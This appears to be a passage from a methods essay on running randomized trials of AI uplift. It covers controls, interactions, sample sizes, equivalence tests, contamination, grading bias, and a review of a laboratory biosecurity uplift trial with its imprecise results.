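The total of 22 needs the fewest assumptions, because it is the effect of access, whatever causes that effect. All the results depend on random assignment and on keeping AI out of the controls, but the others also need the assumptions in their own rows.

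The model contribution of 16 describes what the content would add in any session only if one more assumption holds. Medical researchers make the same assumption when they subtract a placebo group's improvement from a drug group's. According to *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?*, this subtraction requires equal placebo effects in both groups and additivity, meaning that the treatment adds the same amount however large the placebo effect is. In the debugging trial, additivity would mean that the model's answers add 16 points whether or not people have explained their bug.

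The 17 points for the fixed answers don't measure the same thing as the 16, although the numbers are close. Adding 17 to the nonspecific 6 gives 23, one point more than the total. People who know that an AI wrote their fixed answers may be hopeful too, so the sum can include the effect of hope twice. It also leaves out whatever people gain by asking their own questions.

### When the parts don't add up

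To test additivity, researchers have to vary two ingredients independently. Suppose they add the same explanation prompts to the live model, and the average rises only from 62 to 63. The four groups form a two-by-two factorial design, in which every version of one ingredient occurs with every version of the other:

| | No prompts | Explanation prompts | Effect of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 40 | 44 | +4 |
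| Live model | 62 | 63 | +1 |
| Uplift | 22 | 19 | −3 |

Uplift is 22 points without the prompts and 19 with them. The difference between these two uplifts is the interaction:

(63 − 44) − (62 − 40) = 19 − 22 = −3

Subtracting the effects of the prompts gives the same answer, since 1 − 4 is also −3. The extra prompts probably add less with the live model because people using it already explain their bug when they write to it.

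When two ingredients interact, the credit each one gets depends on which is added first. People with neither ingredient score 40 and people with both score 63, a gain of 23 points. If we add the prompts first, they get credit for 4 points and the model for 19. If we add the model first, it gets 22 and the prompts get 1. A common convention is to average the two orders, which gives the model 20.5 points and the prompts 2.5, but this split doesn't tell us how people debug.

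Drug researchers have tested additivity directly, with conflicting results. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, gave healthy volunteers painful injections in the jaw, with or without a painkiller, and varied what they told the volunteers about the painkiller. In the 46 people who finished, the hidden painkiller reduced pain by about 4,650 units and the placebo by about 1,630, for a sum of 6,280, but the openly given painkiller reduced it by only 5,460. Subtracting the placebo effect from 5,460 would have understated the drug's own effect by about 18%.

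Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016), in *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation*, found the opposite in 473 volunteers who took a sedating antihistamine or a placebo. The drug and placebo effects on drowsiness added up to 99 units, but people who knowingly took the drug reported an increase of 140, so the same subtraction would have overstated the drug's own effect. The first result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and the second has wide margins of error, so neither shows how large an interaction to expect elsewhere. But together they are a good reason not to assume that the effects are additive, or that any error will be in a particular direction.

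AI access can interact with another condition strongly enough to reverse a conclusion. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people write an essay justifying a decision, based on a set of documents. People had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a language model at the beginning, throughout, near the end, or not at all. With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse ones. A trial with only one time limit would have missed this reversal.

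Leaving out one of the four groups saves money but makes it impossible to calculate the interaction. *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) compared learning from slides, learning with AI, and learning with AI and structured prompts. Open-ended answers were better with the structured prompts, but AI alone did not improve them as much. The paper concludes that the structure of the interaction with AI matters more than access to it. But no group had slides and structured prompts, so the prompts might have helped just as much without AI.

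*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) similarly randomized novices to four kinds of learning support, but only within the group that used ChatGPT. This is a sensible way to find the best support for ChatGPT users, but it can't show whether the same support would have reduced ChatGPT's advantage by helping the participants who didn't use it.

### How many people each difference needs

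So far the averages have been exact. In a real trial they vary by chance, and the standard error measures how much a difference between two averages typically varies from one repetition of the trial to the next. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, it is

standard error = σ√(2/n)

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would fall short by bad luck. To succeed 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So the true difference, δ, must satisfy

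δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Squaring both sides, solving for n and writing d for the effect size δ/σ gives

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| True difference | Effect size d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 22 points (total uplift) | 1.1 | 13 |
| 16 points (model contribution) | 0.8 | 25 |
| 6 points (nonspecific part) | 0.3 | 175 |
| 5 points (own conversation) | 0.25 | 252 |
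| 4 points (written explanations) | 0.2 | 393 |
| 2 points (belief and replies) | 0.1 | 1,570 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. For very small groups the formula gives slightly too few people, so a careful researcher would add one or two to the 13. With 110 participants, the median that Paskov and colleagues reported, a trial with two equal groups could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. That is enough people to detect a difference of 22 or 16 points, but far too few for a difference of 6.

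*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect size of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no good benchmark. Its stricter p-value threshold of 0.005 raises the number of people needed to detect a 6-point difference from 175 to 296 per group.

The interaction needs many more people because it combines the chance errors of four averages. With n people in each of the four cells, its standard error is σ√(4/n), so

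n per cell = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d²

An interaction of 3 points is an effect size of 0.15, which requires about 1,400 people per cell, or 5,600 in total.

Rules of thumb for the sample size needed to estimate an interaction differ because they assume interactions of different sizes. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends about four times the sample needed for a main effect (the average effect of one ingredient), which is right if the interaction is as large as the main effect. If the interaction is half as large, the factor is 16, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In our example, the average uplift is 20.5 points and the interaction is about a seventh of that, so the factor is nearly 190. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that even an ingredient that removes 70% of an effect requires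 four times as many people per cell.

Few trials need to detect a 3-point interaction, since it would rarely change a decision. A two-by-two trial with 400 people per cell would estimate the interaction to within about 4 points. If the estimate were −3, the researchers could conclude that explanation prompts remove no more than about 7 of the 22 points, which is usually all they need to know.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose researchers recruit 25 people per group, enough to detect the 16-point difference, and also test the nonspecific part. The true 6-point effect will be significant in only about 18% of such trials, because an estimate has to exceed about 11 points to be significant. The significant estimates will average about 14 points, more than twice the true effect. If journals and companies mainly publish significant results, readers will conclude that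 nonspecific effects are large.

### Comparing several groups

Five groups can be paired in ten ways. Even if none of the conditions differed, there would be about a 29% chance that at least one pair looked significant at the usual threshold. Someone who runs all ten comparisons and reports the most striking one will often report noise.

A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, each p-value has to be below 0.017, and detecting the nonspecific part takes 233 people per group instead of 175.

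Testing in an order fixed in advance avoids the need for extra participants. The researchers could test total uplift first, then the model contribution, then the nonspecific part, each at the ordinary 0.05 threshold, and stop at the first non-significant result. This limits the chance of any false alarm among the three tests to 5%. They can still report the remaining seven comparisons as exploratory estimates with confidence intervals.

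In a safety trial, correcting for multiple tests makes a real danger easier to miss. A developer that has to show that uplift is small on each of four tasks before releasing a model doesn't need a correction, because one lucky result isn't enough for the model to pass. However, having to pass all four tests makes a harmless model more likely to fail by chance.

Another mistake is to infer the model's contribution by comparing p-values instead of directly testing the difference in scores between the live model and the responder. Suppose the average scores in a small trial with 25 people per group are 40 with search, 48 with the responder and 52 with the live model. The live model's 12-point advantage over search is significant, and the responder's 8-point advantage is not. This doesn't show that the model's content made the difference, because the live model beat the responder by only 4 points,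 which is well within chance. Data Colada suggests that this kind of reasoning is one reason so many underpowered interaction studies appear to have worked.

### Why finding no difference doesn't show there is none

A non-significant result may not rule out large effects, as in the release decision discussed earlier. With 25 people per group, a real 6-point difference would be non-significant about four times out of five.

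To show that a difference is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter for the decision. Then they test whether the true difference is below the upper margin and whether it is above the lower one. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies within the margins. The rule suggested earlier for release decisions needs only the upper test.

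Suppose the largest tolerable uplift is again 5 points. If a median-sized trial, with 55 people per group, found an uplift of exactly zero, it still couldn't rule out an uplift above 5 points, because its 90% interval would run from −6.3 to 6.3. For an 80% chance of ruling that out, the trial would need 198 people per group if the true uplift was zero, and 550 per group if it was 2 points. A trial designed to detect a large uplift may therefore be much too small to show that a model is safe.

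*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used an equivalence test to compare AI tutors with human tutors. Its 2,383 participants took a practice GRE, a graduate admissions exam, before and after an hour of either tutoring or unrelated educational videos. Gains with AI tutors were 0.58 percentage points smaller than with human tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points smaller to 1.03 points larger. The researchers had set the equivalence margin at a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4.09 points. The whole interval falls within that margin, so the result counts as equivalent.

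That conclusion depends on the video group, because the two kinds of tutoring would also have looked equivalent if neither had taught anything. AI tutoring beat the videos by 6.15 points, so the trial could detect a real gain.

However, the 4.09-point margin was generous. It was about two-thirds of the benefit of AI tutoring, so a tutor could have lost most of that benefit and still counted as equivalent. The actual interval was much narrower, which makes the overall result more convincing than the margin alone would. The claim that one very cheap model matched human tutors is weaker, because its p-value was 0.044 and the researchers tested each tutor separately without correcting for multiple tests.

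Developers now use uplift results in release decisions, which calls for statistical tests because descriptions of behaviour can't rule out an effect of a given size. Some researchers think that uplift trials shouldn't aim for such tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a trial run of a laboratory protocol with volunteers, and recommends detailed descriptions of how AI changes people's work, on the grounds that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That is good advice for a pilot, where seeing how ten people struggle with a pipette may be more useful than an average.

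For these decisions, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. One of its sample texts lists a 30-percentage-point uplift among novices as one of several warning signs. A trial report that names such a figure should also give the confidence interval, so readers can see whether the trial could rule it out.

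### Getting more information from each participant

The easiest way to improve precision is to give participants a short test before random assignment. If scores on it correlate at 0.7 with the final scores, adjusting for them cuts the number of people needed roughly in half. Measuring the nonspecific part would then take about 90 people per group instead of 175. With a correlation of 0.5, it would take about 130.

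Researchers can also give each person several tasks in the same condition and average the scores. With four tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between task scores, 110 people per group would be enough. But 20 people who do ten tasks each still count as 20 people, and an analysis that treats their scores as 200 independent results will make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

Putting every person through both conditions reduces the sample further, because each participant serves as their own comparison. With a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores, 88 people who worked with and without the responder could detect the 6-point difference, instead of 350 people in separate groups. But the first condition may affect performance in the second, which researchers call carry-over. After using a live model, participants may recognise a useless responder at once. Someone who has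 just spent half an hour writing explanations may keep explaining things to herself after the prompts are gone.

Having participants work alone first and with AI second is the weakest version of this design, because practice and fatigue also affect the second round. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analysed an experiment with this order and used an additional group, which worked alone a second time before getting the AI, to separate the effect of AI from those of practice and fatigue. Accounting for practice and fatigue showed that the original analysis had somewhat underestimated the benefit of AI.

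Randomizing the order is better, but it doesn't remove every bias. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that the average over both orders equals

true effect + ½ × (carry-over after the control − carry-over after the treatment)

Carry-over therefore doesn't bias the uplift estimate if it is the same in both orders, even if it is large. But even with randomized order, the estimate would be 3 points too high if using AI lowered later unaided scores by 6 points, as in the larger experiment with fraction problems, and working alone had no effect on later scores.

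Carry-over can also make uplift look too small. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some of the gains from using AI remained in a follow-up exercise without it. Such an effect would raise the unaided scores of people who had AI first.

Many researchers test for carry-over and combine the two periods if they don't find any. Liu and Zhang advise against this because the test is weak. A trial large enough to make the test reliable could detect the treatment effect from the first period alone. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising AI coding agents, found no significant order effects among 16 people, but rightly adds that a sample this small can't rule them out. With 16 people, a study can reliably detect only order effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

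It is better to explain in advance why carry-over should be about equal in both orders, report the first period separately, and calculate how large a difference in carry-over would overturn the result. With 88 people and an estimate of 6 points, the confidence interval would run from about 1.8 to 10.2. A carry-over difference of 3.6 points would bring the lower end to zero. If a difference that large is plausible, the researchers should rely on the first period or use separate groups.

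### Designs for three budgets

**With about 100 people**, a study can use two groups of 50, one with the live model and one with whichever control fits the decision. The margin of error will be about 8 points, which is small enough to detect the 22-point or the 16-point difference. Splitting the same people into five groups of 20 would leave only about a 70% chance of detecting the model contribution and a 16% chance of detecting the nonspecific part. A pre-test is well worth the time at this sample size.

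**About 400 people.** Add a third group, but don't automatically make all three equal. The table compares two ways of dividing 390 people:

| | Equal groups | Unequal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Search, responder, live model | 130, 130, 130 | 175, 175, 40 |
| Margin of error for the nonspecific part (6) | ±4.9 | ±4.2 |
| Margin of error for the model contribution (16) | ±4.9 | ±6.9 |
| Chance of detecting the nonspecific part | 68% | 80% |

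The unequal version moves people from the comparison with the largest difference to where the difference is small. It is better for testing whether nonspecific effects exist, but equal groups are better if the size of the model contribution matters most. Cost is another reason for unequal groups. When a participant costs four times as much in one group as in the other, the most efficient two-group trial has half as many people in the expensive group as in the cheaper one.

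**About 1,500 people** are enough for all five conditions, with 400 each for search and written explanations, 200 for the responder, and 250 each for the fixed answers and the live model. This trial has at least about an 80% chance of detecting every difference in the example except the 2 points for belief and replies. If the question is whether explanation prompts are still useful once people have AI, a two-by-two trial with about 375 people per cell is a better use of the same money.

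Laboratory trials need a different approach because each participant requires equipment, materials and weeks of supervision. Suppose each laboratory participant costs $3,000 and each online participant $30. A third laboratory group of 55 people would cost $165,000 and still be too small to detect a 6-point nonspecific effect. For $10,500, the researchers could first compare search with the responder in 350 people online, using harmless tasks such as debugging or planning an ordinary experiment.

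They could then run the laboratory trial with only two groups, search and the live model. If the trial found an uplift of 22 points with 55 people per group, and the online study found a nonspecific effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the model's estimated contribution would be 16 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

That margin doesn't include the biggest uncertainty, which is whether a nonspecific effect measured in an hour of debugging also applies to weeks of laboratory work. Explaining a plan may help someone notice a missing step, but it won't improve their manual technique. The researchers should therefore use several kinds of harmless task, including one that resembles the planning part of the laboratory work. If the nonspecific effect ranges from 0 to 6 points across those tasks, the model contribution is between 16 and 22 points, before allowing for chance. For a release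 decision, subtracting the smallest of these effects is safer, because subtracting too much would make a dangerous model look less useful than it is.

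## Running the trial so that the groups stay comparable

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but problems can arise later that recruiting more people doesn't correct. A control participant can open a chatbot on her phone, a company can change the model during the trial, or a grader can give the AI group higher marks for tidy paragraphs.

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed the 16 who agreed. They identified nine problems from the interviews and matched them with nine kinds of remedy. Practical remedies, such as restricted laptops and fixed model versions, should reduce contamination and changes in the model. Others help less, such as the shared conventions the experts proposed for choosing a control. These would make trials easier to compare but could also spread a control that doesn't fit the question.

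Expectancy is the hardest problem to fix. Hiding group assignments from graders doesn't change what participants expect, and of the nine remedies, only analysis after the trial is matched to expectancy. That analysis can mislead too, because adjusting for expectations can make a benefit look like a harm, as in the invented trial with skilled programmers. The interviews record what practitioners recommend but don't measure how well it works, and only one of the 16 practitioners worked for an AI company.

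### Who agrees to work without AI

Even when the groups are comparable, the participants may not represent the people the trial is meant to study. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again deciding at random whether AI was allowed on each task. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because more developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some others.

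Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they chose not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and save 10% on the other six. Her average saving would be 26%. If she keeps the first four out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 10%. That is correct for the six tasks she submitted, because they are still randomly assigned, but it badly understates how much time AI would save her across all ten.

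Abandoning a task after assignment does more damage because it undermines the comparison between the groups. If developers give up on long tasks only when they can't use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks are the quick ones, and AI looks less useful than it was even for the submitted work. Researchers can prevent this by setting a time limit and counting how many tasks each group finished within it. They can detect held-back tasks by asking developers, before anyone chooses what to submit, to list the whole week's work and forecast how much time AI would save on each item.

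METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their tasks, but would no longer represent their own work. Assigning each developer to one condition for all their tasks would reduce the problem of developers choosing tasks selectively, but METR expects that even more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would be less precise.

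An existing model is an attractive control for measuring what a new model adds, since nobody has to work without AI. A content-free responder would probably make recruitment harder, because few professionals will want to spend a day explaining their code to something that can't reply usefully, so it is more realistic for short tasks.

### Before anyone knows their group

**AI training.** All participants should get the same lesson in using AI before they are assigned to groups. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used AI might show little uplift now but a lot after six months of practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of laboratory participants who don't know they can upload photos of their experiments and ask what went wrong. A trial without training can therefore miss much of what the model could do.

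Training only the AI group causes a different error, because the lesson may teach part of the task and its effect is then counted as the model's. But training everyone teaches control participants to use the tool they have to avoid. Practice problems from an unrelated subject keep the lesson from helping with the task. After assignment, each group also needs an equally long introduction to its own tool, whether that is the model, the notebook or the responder.

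Researchers should test participants' skill and ask about their AI experience before assigning them to groups, since being in the AI group could change their answers. In trials with fewer than 500 people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends sorting participants by these measures and assigning them in small blocks. For example, two of every four experienced AI users would go to each group, so that chance doesn't put most of them in one group.

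Before collecting data, researchers should publicly register one primary comparison, such as "bugs fixed in an hour with the live model, minus bugs fixed with the responder". The same guidelines ask for a list of ways the trial could fail and how the researchers would notice. With an active control, that list should also include what they will conclude if the control fails. For example, they might commit to reporting only uplift over a weak control, with no claim about the model's contribution, if responder users stop typing within ten minutes on average. Otherwise, they could judge the control by whether they like the result.

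A pilot with 15 people per condition is far too small to measure an effect, but it can reveal a control that people won't use. If one user in five would abandon the responder, the chance that none of the 15 does so is 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%. The researchers should read every conversation, ask people what they thought the replies were for, and run the earlier test in which outsiders try to guess the bug from the replies. They should also check that the task is neither too easy nor impossible, because the conditions can't be compared if everyone scores zero.

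One expert suggested using AI agents as additional pilot participants. These agents could reveal a broken task cheaply, but I don't expect them to get bored with a dull chat partner the way people do.

### While the trial runs

Both groups need the same time limit, pay and access to staff. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests an hourly wage plus bonuses for reaching milestones, because the attackers that safety trials try to represent are highly motivated. Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses also give control participants a reason to cheat. A bonus for the best scores within each group helps a little, since search users then aren't competing against people with AI. Researchers can also make part of the bonus depend on following the rules.

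*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a placeholder interface with the same layout but the AI features switched off. This prevents the benefits of a better editor or a clearer screen from being mistaken for an effect of the AI. But a disabled chat box would keep reminding control participants of what they didn't get, so a notebook in the same place would be better if the comparison allows it.

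Staff can favour one group without meaning to, for instance when an enthusiastic researcher gives AI users a warmer and more detailed introduction. Having staff follow a written script and log every question and answer makes this less likely and easier to detect.

Keeping the groups apart stops them from sharing answers, but it can introduce new differences. In the Gap experiment, one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Groups should swap time slots from day to day so that the time of day doesn't favor one of them. In a laboratory, participants may also share equipment, and one person who contaminates a workbench can ruin other people's samples.

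**Model versions.** An expert working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that the "exact same model" had started refusing more requests during preparations, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If every AI user gets the change at once, the comparison with search remains fair, but it measures a changing product. If only some get it, the AI group receives two different treatments. Researchers should use a dated version that the provider promises not to alter, or run an open-weight model on their own computers. They can also send the model the same 20 test prompts every morning and look for changes in the replies. An older model used as the control needs the same checks.

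Logs should include prompts, replies, searches, active and idle time, and any explanations people write. Idle time is important with AI agents because some developers in METR's study worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends reporting results with and without adjustment for time. The adjusted results need careful interpretation because access to AI can change how long people work, so adjusting for time creates the same problem as adjusting for expectations.

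### When the control group uses AI

Researchers can switch off AI summaries and block chatbots only on laptops they supply. Participants can still use their own phones or, in a trial lasting several days, ask a chatbot at home, so researchers also have to ask them about cheating.

Several experts recommended an "amnesty" after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. An anonymous form that records only the person's group may get more honest answers. It gives the share of each group that cheated, which is enough for a rough correction, though it can't identify the individuals.

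Removing the cheaters is tempting and usually wrong. Suppose the search group has 100 people. Without AI, 20 of them would score 50 − 10 = 40 and the other 80 would score 65. AI adds 10 points for everyone, so the AI group averages 70. Now suppose that the 20 weaker searchers use AI secretly:

| | Search group's average | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 60 | 10 |
| The weaker 20 cheat, and everyone stays in the analysis | 62 | 8 |
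| The weaker 20 cheat, and researchers remove them | 65 | 5 |

Removing the search-group participants who used AI makes the error larger, because it takes weaker members out of the search group but not the AI group. The main analysis should therefore keep everyone in the group the computer assigned them to. Researchers can then calculate a second estimate by dividing the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the groups. Here everyone in the AI group and 20% of the search group used AI, so the measured uplift of 8 gives an estimate of 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10.

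This correction estimates the effect for people who follow their assignment. It assumes that assignment changes scores only through AI use, so it fails if disappointment also lowered the control group's scores.

Participants can cheat at different rates in different active control groups. If people get so bored with a responder that they turn to a real chatbot, their scores rise, and researchers attribute the AI's help to the form of the session, which makes the model's contribution look too small. Researchers should report cheating separately for each control group.

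### Whether each group got what it was supposed to get

After the trial, researchers can check the logs to see whether participants used each condition as intended. If only a third of the notebook group wrote down a possible cause, the trial measured the effect of offering a notebook, which may be much smaller than the effect of explaining. If people in the live-model group sent only two prompts each, a small difference between the groups is weak evidence about how much the model could help someone who used it fully.

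Researchers shouldn't analyze only the people who used their tool properly, since those people are probably more diligent than the rest. Comparing the groups as originally assigned is still valid, but the researchers may have to describe the comparison differently.

### Grading without rewarding polish

Researchers should use an objective outcome where they can, such as an automatic test of the finished code. Some kinds of quality, such as how easy code is to maintain, are harder to test this way. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured maintainability by giving the code to another developer. In the first stage, people added a feature to a web application with or without AI. In the second, new developers extended a randomly assigned piece of this code without AI. Across the two stages there were 151 participants. Developers who extended code written with AI did not differ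 significantly from the others in completion time or in the quality of the result.

The same idea could work for a written plan, by checking whether someone else can follow it to complete a harmless task. But the way the experiment's first stage determined who worked with AI is unsuitable for an uplift trial. Those who did were people who regularly used AI and liked it. Although this made cheating less likely, it meant the two sets of code came from different kinds of developers.

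If people have to grade the work, researchers can remove names and file metadata, shuffle the answers, and choose graders who have no other role in the trial. Graders often can't recognise AI text. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), researchers lightly edited AI-written solutions to resemble students' work, and all but one of the graders said they couldn't tell the difference.

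However, raters who don't know how a report was written can still notice its polish. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* (2025) followed 118 computing students in Sweden who chose how much to use a language model for a report. Other students couldn't identify the reports that a model had drafted and a student had edited, yet they rated these reports as better written. Scores on a supervised exam didn't differ notably. Because the students chose their own method, the ratings may partly reflect differences between the students who chose each one.

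Atlassian, a software company, asked 903 office workers to review a proposal with two deliberate flaws, and randomly varied whether AI had polished the text. Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to notice one flaw and 15% less likely to notice the other, although they spent more time on the review. Managers and people over 45 were largely unaffected. Labelling the polished version an early draft and asking for feedback removed most of the effect. An uplift trial could use experienced graders and tell them to expect errors in every answer.

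Automatic graders can have the same weakness. ETS, the organisation behind the GRE, found that its scoring software gave AI-generated essays higher marks than human raters did. However, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex writing was associated with better peer assessments for ordinary manuscripts but worse ones for manuscripts written with AI. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that style always inflates uplift.

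Each trial can measure its own graders' bias toward polished writing. Researchers could take 50 answers from the search group, have a model polish the wording without changing the content, and mix the polished copies in with the rest, sending each copy to a different grader from the original. If the copies score 3 points higher on average than the originals, style could account for about 3 points of the uplift. Somebody has to check that the polishing didn't fix any mistakes. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar method to test AI graders, with 60 original answers and 180 versions in altered styles, and told the graders to ignore style.

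Separate marks for content and style also help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), three or four graders with postgraduate degrees scored most essays, marking accuracy separately from writing. Graders had a better chance of a bonus if their scores were close to other graders' scores. That encourages consistency, but it might also lead graders to rely on whatever everyone notices first, which could be polish. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum agreement of 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Graders can agree perfectly while missing the same flaw, so trials also need some answers with known errors.

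An outside researcher can check whether the results depend on one grading procedure. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an independent researcher designed three alternative AI grading procedures from the registered plan without knowing which participants had used AI. Participants in all groups should also hear the same thing about who will grade them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people who expected an AI grader wrote their captions differently from people who expected a human.

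### Which way each failure pushes the result

| Failure | Effect on the result | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Keen AI users stay away or hold back tasks | Uplift too small for the wider population | Larger forecast savings on the tasks they held back |
| Control participants abandon hard tasks | Uplift too small if only finished work counts | More unfinished tasks without AI |
| Only the AI group gets training | Uplift too large if the lesson helps with the task | AI group does better on task questions before using the model |
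| AI users hardly use the model | Uplift too small as a measure of what it can do | Few prompts, or simple mistakes in using it |
| Control participants use AI | Uplift usually too small | Admissions, blocked visits, large blocks of pasted text |
| Staff give AI users more help | Uplift too large | Longer or more frequent entries in the staff log |
| The model changes | Either direction | Different replies to the daily test prompts |
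| People give up on the responder | Model contribution too large | Messages and credibility ratings fall early |
| The responder gives hints | Model contribution too small | Outsiders can guess the bug from its replies |
| Graders react to style | Too large if they reward polish, too small if they punish it | Polished copies get different marks |

### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 reporting criteria, but they are for automated tests of models, and its advice on uplift trials is preliminary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines written for these trials, though nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Together they support a basic list:

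- whom the trial was meant to represent, how the researchers recruited participants, and their skill and AI experience
- the task, time limit, pay and bonuses
- the exact model version, its tools, whether its safeguards were on, and the training each group received
- what the control group could use, how the researchers enforced this, and how many people in each group broke the rules
- the registered comparison, any departures from the plan, and the result by original assignment with its confidence interval
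- dropout and unfinished tasks in each group
- who graded the work, what they knew, and how well they agreed

The guidelines ask researchers to justify their control, but neither document asks for evidence that an active control worked. Reports should therefore add:

- which ingredients the control was meant to share with the AI condition, and which it was meant to remove
- the full instructions and replies, with their timing
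- who designed the control and what result they expected
- how credible participants found it, at the start and after using it
- how much people in each group explained, and how long they kept using their tool
- the results of the tests for hints and for grading bias
- what the researchers had agreed to conclude if the control failed

Some details of dangerous-capability trials have to stay secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests giving these to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which can confirm them publicly. The script of a content-free responder contains no hazardous information, so a developer can publish it even when the task is secret.

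## What published dangerous-capability trials can attribute to the model

Most published trials of dangerous capabilities compare people who have AI models with people who have only the internet. None of the trials described here includes a group using a content-free responder or a sham assistant, and only one includes a group using an older model. Readers therefore have to judge how much of each result came from the model's content. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. For an uplift trial, this means checking what both groups had in common and what differed besides the model's answers.

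Hong and colleagues point out that early public studies with human participants, including those that OpenAI and RAND released in 2024, mostly tested written planning and looking up information. Few studies tested hands-on work, and those were very small or short.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory, at a nonprofit called Active Site, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to two groups: 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. Their five tasks imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three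 core tasks.

Before being assigned to one of the two groups, everyone took the same four-hour lesson in using AI, which contained no examples from the study. Both groups had the same laboratory hours and kind of laptop, and neither was allowed to study the subject at home.

Neither the staff who measured the results nor the analysts knew who was in which group. Two couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the groups' samples together. Laboratory instruments supplied most of the measurements, so polished writing couldn't raise anyone's score.

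The researchers also kept most AI out of the control group by blocking chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 control participants reported using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Excluding those four didn't change any conclusion. Participants may under-report cheating, but it would take far more AI use than they reported to hide a large effect.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
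|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main comparison is very imprecise. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6, to about 17%.

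The trial was underpowered because the researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. Outside forecasters predicted lower rates than the researchers did, 27% with models and 12% without, but these were still far too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

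Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right if "large" means something like a tripling, but the trial can't rule out a doubling.

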